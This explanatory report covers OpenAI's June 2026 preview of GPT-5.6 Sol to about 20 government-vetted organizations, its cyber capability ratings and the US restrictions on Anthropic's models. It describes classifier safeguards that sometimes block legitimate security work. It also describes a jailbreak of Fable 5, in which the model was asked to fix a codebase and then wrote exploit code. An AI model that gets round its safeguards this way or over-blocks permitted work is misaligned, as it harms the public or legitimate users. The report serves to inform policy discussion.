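# The roughly 20 organizations given early access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026

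## GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's earlier practice of early access

GPT-5.6 Sol is a large language model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and was the company's flagship in the summer of 2026. Only about 20 organizations could use it during a limited preview that began on 26 June 2026. OpenAI began releasing it to everyone else on 9 July. The company kept the preview group small at the request of the US government and had given the government the organizations' names. It did not publish the names, and no official list has surfaced since.

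The figure of roughly 20 organizations comes from the press, not from OpenAI's public announcement. In that announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), OpenAI mentioned only "a small group of trusted partners". Quartz (2026) reported 20, citing a Bloomberg report on launch details that OpenAI had shared with its employees. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, put the number at about 20. The AI newsletter The Batch noted in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* that OpenAI also did not disclose what kinds of organizations they were.

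### The models and the system card

OpenAI released Sol with two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. The number in a model's name is its generation and the word is its tier, so a later generation can also have a Sol. OpenAI bills by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. A million tokens of output cost $30 from Sol, $15 from Terra and $6 from Luna. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, at half the cost. Only Sol had an "ultra" mode, in which the model assigns parts of a task to several subagents that work at the same time.

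Partners could use all three models through the API, which connects an organization's own software to OpenAI's models, and through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI said on its help page that ChatGPT would not offer GPT-5.6 during the preview. Access was therefore useful mainly to organizations that had their own software to connect or programming work to give Codex. Bloomberg, as cited by Quartz, reported that partners could also reach the models through Amazon's Bedrock platform, which OpenAI did not mention in its announcement.

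On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), its own report on the model's safety tests and safeguards, which includes some results from outside testers. The card covers topics from medical advice to the accidental overwriting of users' files, but the section on hacking is the one relevant to the short list of partners.

### High, but not Critical

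OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, which covers three areas of severe risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It might do that by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

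The threshold for Critical is much higher. A model meets it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's makers, at every level of severity in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* cites an Axios report that OpenAI has since delayed a forthcoming model, Astra, after safety tests rated it Critical.

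OpenAI rated Sol High, along with Terra and Luna, the first time the smaller models of a family had reached that rating in any area. To find out whether Sol was Critical, the company ran it for days at a time against widely used, well-defended programs, including web browsers, in an internal test called VulnLMP. Sol found flaws in how these programs handle memory and wrote inputs that reproduced the resulting crashes. In some cases it also built an exploitation primitive, such as a controlled ability to read or alter memory, which an attacker can use to build a full exploit. It did this with one flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to crash the program. But Sol never produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI attributed this to weak judgment about exploits. Sol searched widely enough, but it was poor at choosing which leads to pursue in depth and at turning crashes into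 something an attacker could control.

Failing to find an exploit in testing is weaker evidence than finding one. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that its evaluations give a lower bound on Sol's abilities, since longer runs or different software around the model might bring out more. In its announcement, OpenAI cited that uncertainty and the general jump in Sol's abilities as reasons for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

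The rating alone does not explain why only about 20 organizations got the model, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.5 High in April and released it to paying ChatGPT users on the day it was announced. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the wider rollout of GPT-5.6 slipped after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity. Sol's score on ExploitBench makes those concerns easy to understand, though the connection is an inference. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and requires the model to turn each flaw into progressively stronger forms of attack. Sol scored 73.5 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 47.9 percent, according to *GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's post ending the preview. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had refused to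 release to the public because of what it could do to software, scored 74.2 percent.

Sol also used about a third as many output tokens as Mythos Preview. At the two companies' list prices, its output cost roughly a twelfth as much, for nearly the same score.

However, OpenAI reports in the system card that Irregular, a security lab that tested Sol for the company, found its offensive skills level with those of GPT-5.5 or slightly better. On the lab's own test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine in the hardest group. It did find serious zero-days in widely used systems, but GPT-5.5 had found the worst of them too. In ExploitBench, by contrast, the model starts with the flaw, a description of it and the patch that fixed it, so a high score shows skill at building an attack once somebody has found the flaw. Sol seems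 to have improved on GPT-5.5 more in building attacks than in finding new flaws.

### Early access to GPT-5.5

OpenAI had previously given selected customers early access to a model. Before releasing GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the company collected feedback on real use cases from "nearly 200 early-access partners". Both OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), include that figure.

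The April group was about ten times the size of the June one, but the two are only loosely comparable. The April partners tried an unreleased model and reported back, and OpenAI soon released it to ChatGPT and Codex subscribers, then to API customers a day later. In June, the launch itself was limited to the partners. OpenAI mentioned no government role in choosing the 200 April partners.

It did not list them either. The launch post does name some of the early testers: the software companies Cursor, Every and MagicPath, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the drug-discovery company Axiom Bio, and two academics, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Dan Shipper, who runs Every, had spent days on a bug in a newly launched app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of the system. He later restored the broken code and gave it to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Only GPT-5.5 produced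 the kind of rewrite the engineer had chosen. Axiom Bio connected GPT-5.5 to its own software and tried it on its hardest drug-discovery tests, and its co-founder reported significant gains in accuracy.

Neither company could have learned that from a public benchmark, because the problems were their own. A business like Cursor, which provides the models to its users inside a coding tool, can also use a few weeks' notice to adapt its product and offer the new model on the first day. Partners also get some publicity, since OpenAI publishes their praise where its other customers will read it.

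Early access shows OpenAI how a model performs on real code and data. It also gives OpenAI endorsements for launch day, but the company chooses which ones to publish, so they are poor evidence of what the typical partner thought. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also wanted to learn whether ordinary users could still get their work done under the new safeguards. These could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and OpenAI warned that they might sometimes block legitimate work, especially in security, where attack and defense look alike at first. Partners put up with the false alarms in return for early access.

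### The restricted cyber releases of April 2026

Nearly 200 companies tried GPT-5.5 shortly before everyone else, which is a familiar kind of product testing. A closer precedent for the June early access came in the same month as GPT-5.5, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model only to selected defenders.

Anthropic acted first, on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Through the Project Glasswing program, Anthropic gave the model to organizations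 whose software many others depend on, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had equally good tools. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the program.

Anthropic named its 11 launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. It did not name more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and Fortune's report on the launch (2026) also gave only their approximate number. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, described by industry but not by name. Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were newly prominent. Anthropic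 said a successful attack on any of these organizations could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the new members included Samsung and NATO.

OpenAI followed on 14 April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its then-current model trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could help an analyst look for malware in a compiled program without the source code. OpenAI offered it through Trusted Access for Cyber, a tiered program it had started in February to give verified security professionals models with fewer cyber restrictions. People who prove their identity get an ordinary model that refuses security work less often, and those who also authenticate themselves as defenders can request a higher tier. GPT-5.4-Cyber was in the top tier and was initially available only to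 vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI also warned that it might impose limits on customers whose arrangements keep it from seeing how they use the model.

Two days later, in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the company named 17 organizations that had signed up to support the program:

- **Banks and investment firms:** Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank
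- **Security and technology companies:** Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, iVerify, NVIDIA, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler

OpenAI published this list of 17 organizations for another program, ten weeks before the early access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so it is not a list of the roughly 20 organizations in the June group. OpenAI also did not specify which of the 17 had access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. The only recipients it explicitly identified were two government bodies that received the model to evaluate it, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute.

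The two companies differed over how many organizations should get access. Anthropic withheld its whole model from the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI offered a model with strong safeguards to the public and a more permissive one to defenders. At an event in Washington on 21 April, it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 of the federal government's cyber defenders. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued that this approach would give more organizations access, including local water utilities. Federal agencies that applied went through the same vetting as commercial customers. On 7 May, OpenAI announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it was moving the program to a cyber version of its newer model, again as a limited preview.

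OpenAI had earlier defended broad access on principle. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the post that introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, the company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, which it hoped to automate over time. In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest general-purpose model, to roughly 20 organizations, few enough for officials to review each name. It did not publish the names or the criteria.

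## The government's request for a short list, June 2026

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organizations after two White House offices asked it to keep the first group small. Federal agencies were still working out how to vet advanced AI models. On 2 June, President Trump had ordered them to create a vetting procedure. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models.

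### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May, with technology executives attending. PBS reported that he canceled the event because he disliked the text, and that he told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China. Tom's Hardware reported that the rejected draft gave the government 90 days of access to a new model before its release. The order he signed on 2 June, without a ceremony, cut that to 30 days.

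The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives instructions to federal agencies, not to companies. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a determination that belongs to the director of the NSA. The other was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer could:

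- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered
- let the government use a covered model for as long as 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it
- "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", who would get the model early to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure

The last provision is the closest thing to a written basis for OpenAI's short list, but it sets no criteria beyond those two purposes and no number of partners, so the limit of about 20 organizations doesn't come from the order. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't set how long only they have it, which in this case was two weeks. News accounts, including The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press report, often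 described the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

All of this was voluntary. The order contains no penalty for a developer that does not take part, and under Section 3(c) agencies may not use Section 3 to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House repeated the point in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and added that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". But Section 3(c) limits only the use of Section 3, so agencies kept whatever powers they had under other laws.

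The 60 days ran until 1 August. OpenAI announced its preview on day 24. According to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, its executives told reporters that day that no voluntary framework existed yet. Officials therefore had no finished framework for classifying GPT-5.6 or choosing its first users. A White House official later told Semafor that the agencies had finished on schedule. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that officials reviewed the current draft with several technology companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Without a published threshold, outsiders could not check whether GPT-5.6 would have counted as a covered model.

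### The restrictions on Anthropic

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked its answers to requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defenders. The government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

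On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security concern they did not define. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, attributes this account to people briefed on the discussions. At 5:21 p.m. the government notified Anthropic of export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Anthropic now needed a license to distribute either model abroad or share it with foreign nationals anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties.

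US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees and foreign customers living in the United States. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Several people told the Times that a message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy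 Jassy, had influenced the White House more than the warnings from other companies.

Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's older and smaller models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed, The Journal reported. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

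The government's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the Times that this was wrong and that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the problem. In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason for the controls, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

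The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it tell a single company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. But customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy, and the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access is not an export. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

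Officials seemed to treat OpenAI differently from Anthropic. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for vetted defenders. The new version scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported no sign of government objections. OpenAI's vetting of users cannot fully explain the difference, since Mythos 5 was also restricted to selected partners. The choice of partners may have mattered, because US officials were worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to some too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

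Semafor was also first to report that Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, the day OpenAI announced its preview. In a second letter, he allowed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that he listed them in an annex he could change "at any time". Earlier in June, about 200 firms had had access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Many of them, including the foreign ones, were still waiting to regain access.

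Fable 5 remained off for four more days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

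### The request to OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI started showing GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before the launch, including at meetings that its chief executive, Sam Altman, held at the White House in early June. The day before that article appeared, an unnamed source told Axios that this work had begun before Anthropic withdrew its models. The talks were therefore not a reaction to the Anthropic episode, though it may well have affected how they ended.

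The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios. They asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration built its testing framework, the same source said in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was holding a limited preview at the government's request, but did not mention the two offices in its announcement.

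Lutnick also discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman on Wednesday 24 June. According to the Axios source, he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* relays a stronger version from the technology news site The Information, in which OpenAI had given officials a plan for a staggered release earlier in the week and Lutnick called Altman to advise against even that until other agencies had signed off. OpenAI went ahead two days after the conversation. It is unclear from the published accounts whether all the agencies had signed off by then or Lutnick had dropped the condition.

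At a question-and-answer session with staff the same Wednesday, Altman said GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this, two people familiar with the matter told The Information. One of them said he called it the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", a forecast that proved accurate. He also wrote that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model".

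In its public announcement on Friday 26 June, OpenAI used milder language, describing the partners as organizations "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing names is a much weaker commitment than letting officials approve each one. The memo describes what happened more accurately, because OpenAI's executives also told reporters on Friday that they were sending the government names and getting feedback.

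The announcement, like the memo, expresses reluctance. OpenAI wrote that a process like this should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company accepted the limit as a short-term step toward wider release while it worked with the administration on the order's framework and a "repeatable process" for later models.

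### "Mythos-like" but below Critical

The government published no explanation of its request. The most direct account comes from an unnamed source, who told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The source denied that the administration was taking a heavier hand in general, and said officials wanted to be sure that the makers of such powerful models had adequate safeguards. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, for CNN, also cites an unnamed source, who said that OpenAI and the administration both saw the model as "on par" with Mythos.

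OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical in cybersecurity, which sounds more reassuring than "Mythos-like", but both descriptions can be true. Critical is a fixed threshold, and Sol did not reach it because it never finished a working attack by itself in OpenAI's tests. "Mythos-like" is a comparison with a competitor's model. Sol could match Mythos Preview at building exploits from known flaws, as it nearly did on ExploitBench, and still fall short of Critical. Such a model can also help a skilled attacker who can supply the missing steps.

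It is less clear which Mythos the source meant. OpenAI's published ExploitBench results compared Sol with Mythos Preview, not the stronger Mythos 5. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Sol appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5. Either comparison would have worried officials who had forced Mythos 5 offline two weeks earlier.

If the government's real concern was safeguards, OpenAI could point to its testing. It had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (a measure of computing time on AI chips) to run automated attacks against its own protections. The attacks searched for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. Even extensive testing might not satisfy officials, though. Anthropic's testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and the government had still imposed controls over a narrow one.

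OpenAI told reporters that its cooperation, unlike Anthropic's, was voluntary. That was legally correct, since Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with penalties in his letter, while OpenAI had received a request. But OpenAI had just watched Commerce use an untested power to take a competitor's models off the market, and the administration considered GPT-5.6 comparable to them. Refusing would have been a considerable risk. The reporting describes no threat against OpenAI, so it is an inference, though a strong one, that the Anthropic case influenced its decision.

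Critics saw a de facto licensing system. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" one "with no consistent rules", Roytburg and Nolan reported. Sacks, who two weeks earlier had accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, now warned against abandoning Trump's pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Dan Shipper of Every, one of the companies that had tested GPT-5.5 early, told Axios that government involvement was "actually super important" but that officials needed to balance safety against broad access. The 2 June order was supposed to provide that balance but, in late June, did not.

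OpenAI had already expected that it might need to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, Axios reported. It had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to around 20. Capability alone does not explain so low a number, because on the same day Lutnick cleared more than 100 institutions for Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards and at least comparable hacking skills. One possible explanation is that officials could approve a subset of the roughly 200 firms already in Anthropic's Glasswing, while OpenAI needed approvals for a new model within days.

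## How the partners were selected

An organization could use GPT-5.6 Sol in the limited preview only if OpenAI chose it and gave its name to the government. OpenAI published the conditions a customer had to meet, but not its reasons for choosing one qualified customer over another. The government published nothing about how it judged the names. Most of the evidence for the government's role comes from OpenAI, in Sam Altman's memo to staff and a briefing that executives gave reporters on launch day.

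### Conditions of entry

*A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, a page in OpenAI's help center, lists the conditions for access. Only organizations that already had an OpenAI account representative could take part. Individuals were not eligible, even with a paid ChatGPT plan. OpenAI contacted the organizations it wanted and did not take applications or keep a public waitlist. Its support staff could not add other organizations.

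An invitation did not guarantee access. Invited organizations had to enroll and then wait, because their access was still subject to review and OpenAI might grant it to customers at different times. OpenAI did not say what the review covered or who carried it out. The reviewer may have been OpenAI, the government, or both.

Partners needed separate approval for the API and Codex. Each approval covered only particular API organizations (the accounts through which a company's software calls the models) or Codex workspaces, so a large company with several accounts could have Sol in one department but not another. A partner's contract with OpenAI determined whether it could build Sol into a product for its own customers. If any contract allowed this, people outside the 20 or so organizations could have used the model without officials seeing their names.

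The help page doesn't cover Amazon's Bedrock platform, the other reported route to early access. A company that buys its AI through Amazon may have no account representative at OpenAI, and it is unclear whether such a company could have qualified.

These requirements ruled out individual programmers, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose some eligible customers over others. They also can't have narrowed the field to about 20 by themselves, since many of the nearly 200 partners that tried GPT-5.5 early presumably had account representatives too. OpenAI called the June group "trusted" but didn't explain how a customer qualified as trusted.

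The preview's stated purpose was to find out whether Sol's safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI may therefore have chosen customers with plenty of everyday tasks and staff willing to report problems, but this is a guess, and OpenAI never presented these as criteria.

### The list and the feedback

On 26 June, OpenAI executives told reporters that the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The executives could not share details of how the White House was approving the customers. Roytburg and Nolan reported the same procedure in Fortune.

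The executives may not have known how officials judged the names, or they may have known without saying so. If they didn't know, OpenAI had to guess which customers officials would accept and had good reason to leave out the doubtful ones. Officials would then have refused few names even if they greatly influenced the list.

"Feedback" could mean an objection to a particular company, a question about its owners or a request for a shorter list. It is also unclear from the published accounts of the briefing which officials read the names. Two White House offices had asked for the limited release, but Lutnick had also taken an interest in it.

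According to OpenAI's executives, the names came from OpenAI. They did not describe officials proposing customers of their own, so the available evidence suggests that officials responded to a list they had not drawn up. Some press reports describe the selection differently. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* called the customers "handpicked by the U.S. government", and The Batch's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* said the government had selected them.

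The government probably did not refuse most of the customers who went without Sol in late June, since OpenAI had never submitted their names. With room for only about 20 organizations, OpenAI had to pass over nearly all its business customers.

The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* cites a Washington Post report that the government excluded some companies on OpenAI's list that were located outside America. The Economist's summary gives no names, number or reasons. If the report is accurate, OpenAI went ahead without some of the companies it had proposed.

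The exchange over names was supposed to continue after the launch. Altman had written of approvals "during this preview period", and Axios reported that OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week. It is unclear whether it did. On 8 July, The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) still put the group at about 20, although the site may have been repeating the launch-day figure.

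### "Shared" or "approved"

OpenAI, Altman and the press described this step differently, and the government seems to have had more power in some accounts than in others.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Taken literally, this means only that officials knew who the partners were. The wording neither implies nor rules out a government veto. On the help page, OpenAI added that it was working "in coordination with the government", which suggests that officials did more than receive a list.

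Altman was more direct in his memo, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. That implies officials could also refuse individual customers, which would amount to a veto in practice. The veto may not have had legal force, since no published account describes an order that would have forced OpenAI to drop a customer.

Altman was explaining to employees why most of their customers would have to wait, while the announcement was for the public and would also be read by the administration. OpenAI was still negotiating with officials about a wider release and had little to gain from publicizing their control over its customer list. That may be why the announcement used softer wording, but OpenAI has not given a reason.

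Most news organizations wrote that the government had "approved" the partners, which doesn't establish whether officials examined each one or could have said no. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) was more specific, saying the government had "individually approved" the names, which implies a separate decision on each. In NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*, the reporter said more cautiously that OpenAI had let the government "vet a list of companies", which fits the executives' account and leaves open who made the final decision.

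Some outlets treated the different wordings as equivalent. On 8 July, The Next Web called the partners "individually approved" in one paragraph and wrote in another that OpenAI had shared their identities. The Washington Post's *OpenAI says the U.S. government will vet users* cited OpenAI's blog post as the source of the news that the government would approve users. But OpenAI used the word "approve" in the memo, not in that post, and reporters got the same impression from the briefing.

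Nearly all the reports that officials approved access trace back to OpenAI, which disliked the procedure and wanted it to end, so they are weaker confirmation than they appear. The Next Web relied on Bloomberg for the claim that officials approved access customer by customer, a phrase that comes from Altman's memo. Quartz also quoted the memo. WIRED and Fortune drew on what OpenAI told reporters on launch day.

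Even so, the evidence suggests that the government had an effective veto. Altman had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff, and the executives' account is compatible with his. If foreign companies were excluded, as reported, the government was using that veto. However, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied in July that any permission for the wider release was "required or granted". That denial concerns what the law required, and OpenAI could have thought it unwise to ignore an objection even if it was legally free to do so.

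### A security firm with earlier access

To see how the conditions worked together, suppose a security firm with 40 employees looks for flaws in its clients' software. It used GPT-5.6 as an alpha tester in May, before the preview began. It also belongs to Trusted Access for Cyber, and its analysts use GPT-5.5-Cyber every day. The firm seems an obvious candidate for the preview.

OpenAI told former alpha testers that they were not guaranteed a place in the preview and should follow their account representative's instructions. At least one tester lost access to the model. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reports that Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, praised Sol's ability to operate a computer and wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access. The quoted post gives no date or reason for the loss, so it doesn't prove that the start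 of the preview caused it.

Membership in Trusted Access for Cyber doesn't get the firm into the preview either, because OpenAI ran the preview as a separate program. The firm's analysts can still use GPT-5.5-Cyber, but passing the identity check for Trusted Access doesn't give them GPT-5.6 Sol.

The firm has to meet the same conditions as any other customer. Without an account representative, it cannot proceed. A representative can tell the firm its status, but it still needs an invitation. To get one, OpenAI has to choose it over other eligible customers for one of about 20 places.

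OpenAI also has to give the firm's name to the government. If officials object, the firm probably won't get access. It may never learn that OpenAI proposed it, and there are no published criteria and no way to appeal. Roytburg and Nolan reported critics' warnings that a system without these protections leaves room for discrimination between companies.

Suppose officials don't object, and the firm enrolls and waits for the remaining review. OpenAI has not said whether it invited customers before or after hearing from the government, so the order is uncertain. When approval comes, it covers one API organization and no Codex workspace, so the firm can connect Sol to its own scanning software, but its programmers can't use the model in Codex. Sol's safeguards may also delay or block some of the scanner's requests.

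Neither the firm's earlier alpha testing nor its membership in Trusted Access got it through any of these steps. They might have helped indirectly, since OpenAI's staff would already know the firm and could expect useful feedback from it. OpenAI wrote that alpha testing did not "by itself guarantee" a place, which leaves open the possibility that it helped. It was firmer about Trusted Access, writing that membership did not "provide or indicate" access.

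### Nationality, security work, size and politics

With no official criteria to go on, commentators inferred their own. The best supported is that officials wanted American companies first.

In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz assumed that early access would go almost entirely to Americans and thought this would be a big problem. He quoted the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who called the new policy "CFIUS-but-for-API-access". CFIUS is the federal committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies, case by case, for national security risks. Both men were reacting to the first news of the policy and had no information about the list.

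Later evidence partly supports them. The only reported refusals concerned companies outside the United States. OpenAI executives told WIRED they planned to add customers the following week, "including some international partners", which suggests the first group had few or none. Two days before the general release, OpenAI wrote on X, "We're expanding preview access globally now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

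But this doesn't amount to an Americans-only rule. The Economist reported that the government excluded "some" foreign companies, so it may have accepted others. OpenAI also planned to add international partners during the preview, which suggests that it expected foreign companies to wait longer, not that officials had barred them altogether.

A company may also employ people from outside the country where it is based. When Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 26 June, he let the American companies on his list give the model to their foreign employees, NPR reported. It is unknown whether OpenAI's partners had any such rule.

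A second theory is that the government favored organizations that do security work. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* compared the preview with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security teams. The comparison makes sense because officials were worried about hacking and Trump's 2 June order mentions protecting critical infrastructure as a purpose of early access.

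News coverage may have strengthened that impression by reporting on OpenAI and Anthropic together. The Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted Anthropic's description of the organizations regaining access to Mythos 5 as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". OpenAI gave no such description of its own partners.

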